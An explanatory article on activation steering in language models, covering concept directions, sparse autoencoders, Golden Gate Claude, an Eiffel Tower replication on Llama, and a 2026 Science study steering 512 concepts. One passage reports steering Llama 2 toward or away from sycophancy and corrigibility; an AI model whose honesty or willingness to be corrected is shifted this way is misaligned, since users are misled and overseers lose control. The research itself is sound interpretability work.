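# Finding and steering hidden concepts and biases inside large language models

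## What a concept looks like inside a language model, and how it is turned up or down

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it calculates how likely every possible next word is, picks one and repeats. Its intermediate calculations are long lists of numbers that nobody designed for people to read. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that track recognisable things, such as a cheerful mood, a persona, a political leaning or a famous bridge. Adding such a pattern to the numbers while the program runs often strengthens that concept in the text, and subtracting it often weakens it. Researchers call this steering. Press coverage of a 2026 study in the journal *Science* compared it to a volume knob. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what the patterns are and how the adding works.

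### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, follows the word "cat" through a typical model. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an identification number, such as 1777. A lookup table turns that number into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers whose values come from training. The list then passes through a series of processing steps called layers, or blocks. Each layer changes the list based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. A final step converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one, perhaps "sleeps", adds it to the text and repeats the process.

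An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. Many early steering experiments used Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. It has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a prompt of a hundred tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the activation passed between layers as a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back in, without overwriting what was there. At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, and whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it. This largely explains why an intervention as crude as steering can work. A researcher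 who adds a list of numbers to the residual stream halfway through the model is doing what every layer already does, and the later layers read the addition along with everything else.

### Concepts as directions

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which has distances and directions as a map does. The idea that directions in such a space carry meaning predates today's models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that, in the lists of numbers an earlier kind of language model used to represent words, "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". A single direction from male to female seemed to fit many pairs of words. The result was less reliable than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that using one popular set of these lists solved 75% of such analogies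 on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

The modern form of the idea, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and that the distance along a direction gives the concept's intensity. A concept vector is an arrow that points in such a direction. If the hypothesis holds for cheerfulness, every activation has a cheerfulness score, and moving the activation along the arrow should make the text more cheerful. Ideally, the arrow would also point the same way in every context, and moving along it would not affect any other concept. Braun lists these as separate conditions and notes that real directions tend to meet them only in part.

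The idea that models represent concepts as directions remains a hypothesis, and its plausibility depends on how it is worded. The strong version is that models represent *all* concepts this way, but researchers have already found exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that only *some* concepts are directions, is much easier to defend. Lee and colleagues object that it is too easy, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They want researchers to specify one model, one place inside it, one concept and one set of test data for every claim.

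An experiment with the board game Othello shows that how a concept is defined can affect how well it can be read from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of games. Simple linear methods could tell from its activations whether a stone was black or white with 62 to 75% accuracy. The same methods reached 99% when the researchers tested whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" instead. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by their color.

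A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably tracks more concepts than that. The usual explanation, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises, is the superposition hypothesis that networks use directions *almost* at right angles, which causes some interference between concepts. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of concepts can then grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers are restricted to reading them linearly. Because of the interference, steering a model along one concept's direction is likely to push it slightly along many others.

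### From text to vector

The general recipe is short. Researchers collect texts with the concept and texts without it, as alike as possible in other respects. They run the model on both sets and record the activations at some layer. From these they extract a concept vector *v*. Then, while the model writes, they replace the activation *h* at that layer with

*h* + α*v*

where α is the steering strength. A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. The model's own parameters stay as they were, so that anyone who stops adding the vector has the original model back.

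Methods differ mainly in how they extract *v*. The simplest, called difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. This cancels out what the two sets of texts share but keeps any other differences between them. If the happy texts have more exclamation marks than the others, the "happiness" vector will partly represent exclamation marks.

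A linear probe is a small predictor trained to tell from an activation whether a concept is present. It learns one weight for each number in the activation, and the weights together form a direction. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study the middle layers of a network. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes later work that used linear methods to find representations of geography and historical time, and a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones across many topics.

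Principal component analysis finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. If the points are differences between paired activations, most of the variation should come from the concept, so this axis can serve as the concept's vector. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) mostly used this method in *Representation Engineering*, typically with 5 to 128 texts. The method finds the axis without labels, but it doesn't determine which direction along the axis means more of the concept, so in some tests they used a few labelled examples to decide.

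Some of the best-known experiments use more complex methods. Sparse autoencoders break activations into many features without labels, and recursive feature machines repeatedly learn the directions that matter for predicting a label. Researchers still steer the model by adding the resulting direction to its activations.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose a model's activations had three numbers instead of 4,096. Over a set of cheerful texts the average activation is (3, 2, 1), and over a matching set of neutral texts it is (0, 2, −3). The difference in means is (3, 0, 4). Its length is the square root of 9 + 0 + 16, which is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the concept vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one. The middle number is zero because the two averages are the same there.

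To score a new activation, (1, 1, 1), we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the concept vector, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and add the products: 0.6 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.4. Steering with a strength of 5 adds (3, 0, 4) to the activation, giving (4, 1, 5), which scores 6.4. Steering with a strength of −1.4 instead gives (0.16, 1, −0.12), which scores 0.

The neutral average scores −2.4, so a score of zero does not mean that the text is neutral. The steered activation scores 6.4, far above the cheerful average of 2.6. Later layers may therefore receive an activation unlike any they processed in training, which is one explanation Braun considers for why strong steering can spoil a model's writing.

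Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) followed the same steps in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*. They gave two small models arithmetic problems, each with a worked solution that contained deliberate mistakes. One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, got about 40% of the answers right when the prompt ended in a word such as "Wait", but only 5% when it ended in a word such as "Answer". The researchers subtracted the average activation at words like "Answer" from the average at words like "Wait" to get a vector for reconsidering. Adding this vector encouraged the model to check the reasoning and reversing it discouraged checking, though discouraging it was considerably easier.

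Experiments of this kind can also test whether a model uses information about a concept when it writes, which a probe cannot do. An accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Lee and colleagues find that researchers often conflate the two claims. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Zou and colleagues therefore treat correlation as weaker evidence than the effects of stimulating or suppressing a pattern. They also recommend removing the pattern to see whether performance drops, then restoring it to see whether performance recovers.

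### Where the method came from

Researchers working on image generators had learned some years earlier that a shift along the right direction could put a smile on a face. For language models, the term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They tested whether a vector could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce a given sentence word for word. They searched for a separate vector for each sentence by trial and correction, and almost always succeeded in the middle layers. The method failed badly at the very start or the very end of the network. They then averaged the vectors for negative restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for positive ones, and added multiples of the result to the vector for "the taste is excellent!". At multiples of 0.5 and 1, the output did not change. At 1.5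 the model began to repeat itself about a bitter taste, and at 2 it wrote "the taste is unpleasant."

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, activation addition, that doesn't need the search. It runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and uses the difference between their activations as the steering vector. With that vector added, a larger GPT-2 continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it. Each vector came from a single pair of prompts, but the researchers tried many pairs to find ones that worked, and they also list failures.

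Zou and colleagues named the area "representation engineering" a few weeks later and extended it to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and bias. They treated reading a concept and controlling it as parts of the same research programme. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) then replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so that most of what was unrelated to the behaviour would average out. One of the resulting vectors was for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When asked whether people should eat only dessert, Llama 2 called it a great idea with the vector at a strength of +2 and recommended a balanced diet at −2.

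Their results for the 13-billion-parameter model are less consistent than the dessert example suggests. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people modify it, the average probability of the matching answer rose with steering strength, from 0.45 at −1 to 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at +1. For sycophancy, the same three settings gave 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering toward sycophancy did not increase it, at least on multiple-choice questions.

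### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting and fine-tuning are older ways to change what a model writes. Prompting means asking for what one wants in the input, and fine-tuning means training the model further on examples so that its parameters change. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's possible behaviours as a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the ground, a prompt sets where the path begins, and steering deflects the path along the way.

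Steering allows finer adjustment than a prompt because α can take any value, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. It also takes less computation than fine-tuning and is easy to undo. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on a thousand examples took ten minutes on two. However, Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill, as fine-tuning can, because it works with what is already in the model. Steering can also be combined with prompting. In the corrigibility test above, an instruction to be corrigible raised the score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93.

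The methods also differ in the access they require. Anyone with a chat window can write a prompt. Fine-tuning requires a way to change the parameters and the computing power to train them. Steering needs no training, but it requires a way to read and alter activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. Turner and colleagues noted in 2023 that the interfaces through which companies sell access to their models generally do not allow this. Researchers therefore study steering either on models with public parameters, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, or inside the company that built the model.

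## Making a model talk about one landmark: the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower

The methods described so far start with a concept that researchers have chosen and a set of texts that contain it. In May 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported working in the opposite order on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time. Its researchers first broke the model's activations into millions of recurring patterns and then looked at what each one stood for. One pattern tracked the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up far enough, the model mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any question and described itself as the bridge. Eighteen months later David Louapre tried the same thing with the Eiffel Tower on a small public model, measured the results, and found it much harder than Anthropic's report had suggested.

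### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers find the patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network they train separately from the language model. The SAE takes in an activation and rebuilds it as closely as it can from only a few items, called features, on a very long list. Without this limit, the network could just copy the activation.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the two halves of the network. The first half, the encoder, holds a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* for every feature. It multiplies the activation *x* by the weights, adds the constant and replaces any negative result with zero:

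*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The result *f*ᵢ is the level of feature *i*, and a feature with a level above zero is active. The second half, the decoder, holds a direction *d*ᵢ for every feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's level and adds up the results, together with a fixed offset *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to keep both the squared distance between the original *x* and the copy *x̂* and a penalty small. The penalty is the sum of all the levels, each multiplied by the length of its direction. Because of the penalty, a feature is used only if it noticeably improves the copy, so nearly all features are at exactly zero for any given token. If the penalty didn't include length, the network could avoid it by shrinking every level and lengthening every direction to compensate, without using fewer features.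 *LangFIR* (2026) describes two alternatives to the penalty: keeping only the *K* highest levels, or setting a level to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.

The network learns its features without labels for concepts such as bridges. If the superposition hypothesis is right and any one passage of text involves only a few concepts, then a list of directions that can rebuild every activation from a few entries is a reasonable guess at the model's concepts. It is still a guess, because training rewards accurate copies of the activations and few active features, and neither guarantees that a feature will make sense to a person.

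Templeton and colleagues trained three of these networks on the residual stream at Claude's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and their reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest network, about 65% of the features were "dead", or never active over ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

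### Giving the features names

A trained SAE supplies directions without labels. To interpret a direction, researchers collect the texts on which its level is highest and look for what they have in common. For feature 31,164,353 in the largest network, the top texts all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. At lower levels, the feature was also active on other bridges and tourist attractions. To check the proposed label on more texts, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about a thousand passages fitted it. The passages with high levels consistently fitted the label.

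The feature activated on mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Greek, Russian and several other languages, so it probably did not just track the English words. It also activated on a photograph of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Features with nearby directions had related meanings, and Anthropic lists Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo* among them.

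With this approach, a single compute-intensive training run yields millions of candidate concept vectors, including some that nobody would have thought to look for. But the concept someone wants may be missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Concepts that were rare in the training text were the most likely to be missing. Larger SAEs also tend to split concepts. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest.

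### Clamping a feature

The steering in the previous section added the same multiple of a vector to every activation. Anthropic's researchers instead fixed one feature's level at a chosen value, which they call clamping. They ran an activation through the SAE, replaced the feature's level with that value, and decoded the result. They then added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not damage the model's other information, and passed the edited activation to the later layers.

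Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write these steps out as formulas, and most of the terms cancel. If *d* is the feature's direction, *f* its current level and *k* the value to which the researcher clamps it, the edited activation is

*h* + (*k* − *f*)*d*

Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with a strength that changes from token to token. Suppose *k* is 8. On a token where the feature is inactive, clamping adds 8*d*, as steering with a strength of 8 would. On a token where the level is already 6, clamping adds 2*d*, while ordinary steering would still add 8*d* and bring the level to 14. The two methods differ most once the model has begun writing about the topic, because the words it writes raise the feature's level.

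### Golden Gate Claude

The researchers measured clamp values in multiples of a feature's maximum level on the SAE's training text. They clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally answered that it had none because it was an AI model. With the feature clamped, it wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and, according to Anthropic, described the bridge as its body.

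Ten times the maximum is far above the feature's normal range, but the researchers usually had to go beyond that range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because a concept normally activates several related features at once, and they were changing only one. The value they needed varied by feature, and they typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

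The researchers also compared features with difference-in-means vectors for seven concepts. They built each vector from only one or two examples with the concept and one or two without it. The vectors worked about as well as the features for two concepts and failed for the other five. With so few examples, the comparison tests how convenient the methods are more than how well they can work, and the researchers expected that vectors made from more data might match or beat features.

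About two days after the paper appeared, Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, calls the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and says that nobody had fine-tuned the model or prompted it to play a part.

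The effects on the model's answers were imprecise, even if the change to its activations was precise. *Golden Gate Claude* (Willison, 2024) reproduces a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that the model wrote for a user. The ingredients include baked bricks and a gallon of seawater, and the instructions call for using a helicopter and pouring warm chocolate over the bridge. The recipe is about the bridge and can't be used to make pretzels. A notice below the chat told users not to expect reasonable responses.

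### The Eiffel Tower on a small public model

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to repeat the demonstration on a model that anyone could download, and knew of no earlier public attempt. Louapre chose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta. Other researchers had already trained SAEs for it and published the features on Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can search features by topic and try steering with them.

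A search found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across the seven layers that had SAEs. Features in early layers tend to track particular input words, and features in late layers tend to track the words the model is about to produce, so Louapre looked in the middle layers. Layer 15 had one clear candidate, feature 21,576. The texts that activated it most were travel writing about the tower, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

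Trying strengths by hand gave confusing results because the strength that worked depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

To choose a value systematically, Louapre borrowed a scoring scheme from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The three ratings *a*, *b* and *c* were then combined into their harmonic mean:

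3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

The harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero. An unsteered model that never mentions the tower but otherwise writes perfectly is rated 0, 2 and 2, so its harmonic mean is 0. Its ordinary average is 1.33, higher than anything steering achieved, so using that average would always make no steering the best choice.

Louapre then ran 50 prompts at a range of strengths, adding the vector in the usual way. Below a strength of 5, the model behaved normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often while the other two ratings fell, with most of the change coming abruptly between 7 and 9. Above about 10, the model stopped mentioning the tower too and wrote strings such as "E E E E". The best combined score was at 8.5, but the curve was noisy, so that figure is only a rough estimate.

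The size of a typical activation in this model is roughly equal to the layer number, so about 15 at layer 15. The best steering strength was therefore a little over half the size of the activation it was added to. It was also about 1.8 times the feature's highest recorded level.

On 400 new prompts, with longer answers, steering at 8.5 scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The combined score averaged 0.44. Since the lowest combined score above zero is 1, at least 56% of the answers must have received a zero on at least one of the three ratings. Many answers had the tower or good writing, but not both. An unsteered model whose prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response averaged 1.67.

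### What clamping, tuning and extra features added

Clamping the feature, as Anthropic had done, put the tower into more answers without lowering the other ratings. AxBench had found the opposite on Google's Gemma models, so the result may depend on the model or the concept. Louapre suggests that other features might act against the tower feature when its level is too high, and that holding the level fixed counteracts them. This would fit some answers, such as one in which the model claims to be the Eiffel Tower and then takes it back, but Louapre has not yet tested the idea.

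Much of the lost fluency came from repetition, which two standard text-generation settings reduced. A lower temperature makes the model favour its most likely next words more strongly, and a repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Fluency and instruction following improved, and the text still mentioned the tower. However, these settings suppress a symptom of pushing the feature too hard and don't make the feature better at controlling the concept. AxBench left the penalty out on the grounds that it made for an unfair comparison.

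Louapre expected a larger gain from steering several Eiffel Tower features at once. If the SAE had split the concept into pieces, activating only one would put the model in an unnatural state, while activating all of them should bring it closer to its state when reading about the tower. Steering eight features means setting eight strengths, which gives too many combinations to try one by one. Louapre therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a rough statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. Steering two features, and then eight, worked only marginally better than steering one. Fluency and instruction following rose slightly, and mentions of the tower fell slightly.

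One explanation is that the features were redundant rather than complementary. Several of the texts that most activated the layer 15 feature also activated the one in layer 19. Another is that the scores were too noisy for the search to find the best setting.

### Why the original looked easy

Anthropic reported useful results at five to ten times a feature's maximum, which would mean strengths of about 25 to 50 for the Eiffel Tower feature, but Llama almost always produced gibberish above 20. Louapre could not explain the difference, and wondered whether the cause was Claude's greater size or a particularly good choice of feature.

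Part of the difference may come from measuring steering strength in multiples of a feature's maximum, which is a different fraction of the activation's size in each model and for each feature. For the Eiffel Tower feature, the maximum was about a third of the activation's size, so doubling it added a vector more than half as large as the activation. If the bridge feature's maximum was a much smaller fraction, ten times that maximum could have added a vector of comparable relative size.

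The choice of questions probably mattered too. Claude's most famous answer came from a question about itself. Llama also answered "Who are you?" well at a strength of 8, which still had little effect on its response to a request for business ideas. The standard for success differed as well. A visitor to Anthropic's research demonstration who asked for a recipe and got an unusable one about the bridge would have enjoyed it, but Louapre's judge model would have given that answer full marks for the concept and very low marks for following the instruction. Anthropic never published an average score over hundreds of ordinary requests, so the gap between the two experiments may have more to do with how success was judged than with how the models behaved.

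### How often such features work

In both experiments, raising one feature made the model mention the landmark in answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. But Anthropic picked the bridge feature from millions, partly because it was easy to interpret, so its success doesn't show how well steering would work with the others.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, randomly sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that many features that detect a concept do little to make the model produce it. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no effect, and turning it up high made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Turning up a feature for hair in layer 22 did steer the model, which wrote a fluent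 sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers first identified the words that each feature's direction would make most likely if the model converted it straight into output. They then amplified the feature on a neutral phrase and checked whether those words became likely. Even a lenient cut-off on this test removed about 60% of the features, and the remaining ones steered better. On AxBench at layer 20, the average score was 0.29 without the test and 0.55 with the strictest cut-off, compared with 1.08 for prompting.

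The test probably misses some useful features. Neuronpedia lists "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", which have little to do with Paris, among the words that the Eiffel Tower feature directly favours. The feature must affect the text mainly through what later layers do with it, which a check for those words would not detect. Arad and colleagues found that features in middle layers tend to score low both as detectors and as producers of particular words.

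Other selection methods have also helped. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that the simplest method, taking the features whose levels correlate best with the desired behaviour, often does not pick the best ones for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, discarded those with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one for all. On AxBench, the selected features came close to a common form of fine-tuning but did worse than prompting. Like Arad and colleagues' scores after filtering, this result covers only the features that passed selection, so it does not show how likely steering is to work for a topic chosen in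 advance.

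## Finding 512 fears, moods, experts, places and personas: the 2026 Science study

Daniel Beaglehole and Mikhail Belkin of UC San Diego, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of MIT and Enric Boix-Adserà of the University of Pennsylvania took a list of 512 concepts and looked for each one separately. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers instead have to search millions of features for the concept they want. The paper, "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models", appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

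In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, Radhakrishnan compares the unlabelled search to fishing for a single species with a big net, and the team's own method to using the right bait, which is a set of labelled prompts. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding a concept and steering the model towards it took fewer than 500 prompts and less than a minute on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. At that rate, all 512 concepts would take under nine hours for one model. The targeted search takes far less computation than training an SAE, but it finds only concepts that somebody has named.

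The method also finds a direction separating any two sets of prompts that differ, whether or not the model represents anything like the intended concept. To learn whether a vector worked, the researchers had to steer with it and read the answers.

### From a concept to a set of prompts

The concepts fall into five classes of about a hundred each. One class is "topophiles", people who love a particular place. The test questions below come from *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), a follow-up that reuses the same concepts, training prompts and tests.

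| Class | Examples | One of the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fears | marriage, insects, buttons, bacteria | What is the scariest thing in the world? |
| Experts | social influencer, medievalist, number theorist | What's a question that got you hooked? |
| Moods | boastful, detachedly amused, overjoyed | How are you feeling today? |
| Topophiles | Boston, Kuala Lumpur, Cairo | If you could instantly master any skill, what would it be? |
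| Personas | Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson, Aristotle | Describe your work in a way a 5-year-old can understand. |

Each training prompt asks the model for its thoughts on one of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it" and "Truth is objective". All five classes use the same statements. Half of the prompts begin with a prefix that calls up the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" for the fear of marriage. MIT News describes a smaller set for the "conspiracy theorist" concept, with 100 prompts of each kind.

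The statements are unrelated to marriage, and the two halves contain different statements, so the main consistent difference between the halves is the prefix. Every prompt ends with the same few template tokens, which mark where the model's answer begins. The researchers recorded the activation at one of these tokens, at every layer, before the model started its answer. Because this token is identical in all 400 prompts, any difference in its activation must come from the text before it.

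### How a recursive feature machine finds the direction

The result is 400 activations per layer, labelled 1 if the prompt had the prefix and 0 if it did not. The *Science* team extracted a vector from them with a recursive feature machine (RFM), an algorithm that three of them had presented in the same journal in 2024. According to the abstract of a Fields Institute talk on this work, *Feature learning, alignment and the linear representation hypothesis*, RFMs were originally meant to find the relevant columns in tables of data. An RFM trains a model to predict the labels, finds which directions its predictions depend on, and retrains it with those directions emphasised.

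Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the *Science* paper, give the algorithm in full. It starts with a measure of how similar two activations *x* and *z* are, called a Laplace kernel:

*K*(*x*, *z*) = exp(−√((*x* − *z*)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *z*)) / *L*)

Here *M* is a matrix, a square grid of numbers, that sets how much each direction counts towards the distance between *x* and *z*. In the first round *M* is the identity matrix, so the square root is the ordinary straight-line distance. The similarity is 1 when the two activations are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant *L* sets how fast it falls.

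The predictor compares a new activation with all the training activations and adds up the similarities, each with its own weight:

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + *a*₂*K*(*x*, *x*₂) + … + *a*ₙ*K*(*x*, *x*ₙ)

Kernel ridge regression chooses the weights so that *f* is close to 1 on the prompts with the prefix and close to 0 on the others. The "ridge" is a penalty on large weights, which makes the predictor less likely to fit noise in the data. The weights have an exact solution, *a* = (*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹*y*, where *K* holds the similarities between all pairs of training activations, *y* holds the labels and λ sets the size of the penalty. With 400 prompts, this means solving 400 equations in 400 unknowns. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, which is a large part of why the method needs little compute.

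Next comes the gradient of the predictor, ∇*f*(*x*). This is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation, and each slope is the rate at which the prediction changes as that number increases. The algorithm calculates the gradient at every training activation, multiplies it by itself to make a grid of products, and averages the grids:

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ

This is the average gradient outer product. For any direction *u* of length one, *u*ᵀ*Mu* is the average of (*u* · ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ))², the squared slope of the predictor along *u*. A large value means that moving an activation along *u* changes the prediction a lot, and a value near zero means that it hardly changes it.

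The new *M* then replaces the old one in the kernel, which gives more weight to differences along important directions and less to the rest, and the algorithm fits the predictor again. After several rounds, it takes the top eigenvector of *M*, the direction with the largest average squared slope, and scales it to length one to get the concept vector. Squaring discards the sign, so the researchers flip the vector if the labels decrease along it. They repeat this procedure for each layer.

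### Why the gradient picks out the right direction

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. The first is higher when the prompt has the prefix. The second varies a lot with the subject of the statement but is irrelevant to the label. After one round of fitting, the gradients at four training points might be (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The slopes for the first number are large. Those for the second reflect only chance patterns in the sample, so they are small and negative as often as positive.

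For the gradient (2, 0.5), the grid of products has 4 and 1 in its top row and 1 and 0.25 in its bottom row. Averaging all four grids gives a matrix with 2.5 and 0.25 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the relevant direction. In the next round, a gap of 1 in the first number counts as a distance of √2.5, or about 1.58, while a gap of 1 in the second counts as 0.5. The subject of the statement now has less influence on the predictor, so the next gradients should be cleaner.

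Principal component analysis might have failed here because the paired prompts were about different statements, so their differences included the subject matter. The method would pick out the subject if that varied more than the prefix. The RFM avoids this by using the labels. Because it uses squared slopes, which cannot cancel out, it can also handle a concept that appears at both very high and very low values of some number. A difference in means could be zero for such a concept.

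A direction that separates two sets of activations well may still be bad for steering. Beaglehole and colleagues raise this problem for translation. Suppose, for example, that every English sentence has an activation (*x*, 0), where *x* lies between 0 and 10 and represents the meaning, and that its Chinese translation has the activation (*x* + 3, 1). The second number alone separates the languages perfectly, so a good detector could use the direction (0, 1). But translating a sentence requires adding (3, 1), because adding (0, 1) would produce Chinese with a different meaning. Difference in means would find the direction (3, 1), but an RFM probably would not.

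In real models, though, the vectors researchers found by classification did steer, even from English to Mandarin. They call the reason a fundamental open question.

### How the researchers scored the 512 concepts

To steer a model, the team added each layer's vector to every token's activation at nearly every layer. For the smallest Llama model in the benchmark, with 8 billion parameters, they used strengths between 0.55 and 0.8. Louapre steered the same model toward the Eiffel Tower at a single layer and needed a strength of about 8.5. In the *Science* study, the team made a small addition at each of 31 layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward to the next layer. If all 31 vectors pointed the same way, a strength of 0.7 would add up to about 22.

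Davarmanesh and colleagues describe the scoring method, which they reused unchanged. The steered model answers five questions for each class of concepts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores each answer 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it does not. The researchers try several steering strengths and keep the best score for each question. A concept's score is the average over its five questions, and the benchmark result is the average over concepts.

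A result of 80% is therefore an average. Four concepts in five could have worked on every question and the rest on none, or every concept could have worked on four questions in five.

Keeping the best score also overstates how well steering would work for a user. The team tried six strengths for the Llama models. If an answer had a one-in-five chance of passing at each strength, independently of the others, the question would pass at least once 74% of the time. Answers at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but a user who must set one strength in advance will get a lower score than the benchmark reports. Three people who worked on the *Science* study later co-wrote *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026), which says that a fixed strength systematically steers some inputs too little and others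 too much.

The questions also make the test easier. Asking for the scariest thing in the world makes bacteria an obvious answer for a model steered towards a fear of them, whereas Louapre's prompts had nothing to do with Paris. The printed examples also ask for answers of 20 words or less, which leaves little room for the repetition that ruined many of the Eiffel Tower answers. However, the judge checks for the specific concept. When Davarmanesh and colleagues steered Llama towards a fear of bacteria with the *Science* team's settings, its answer described shuddering and being trapped in a never-ending nightmare, which had nothing to do with bacteria.

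### Which models could be steered, and how far

ScienceBlog reports that steering succeeded for roughly 80% of the 512 concepts in Llama 3.3 70B and about 63% in the older Llama 3.1 70B, both of which have 70 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Davarmanesh and colleagues got an average of 49% with the *Science* team's settings, ranging from 10% for fears to 99% for moods.

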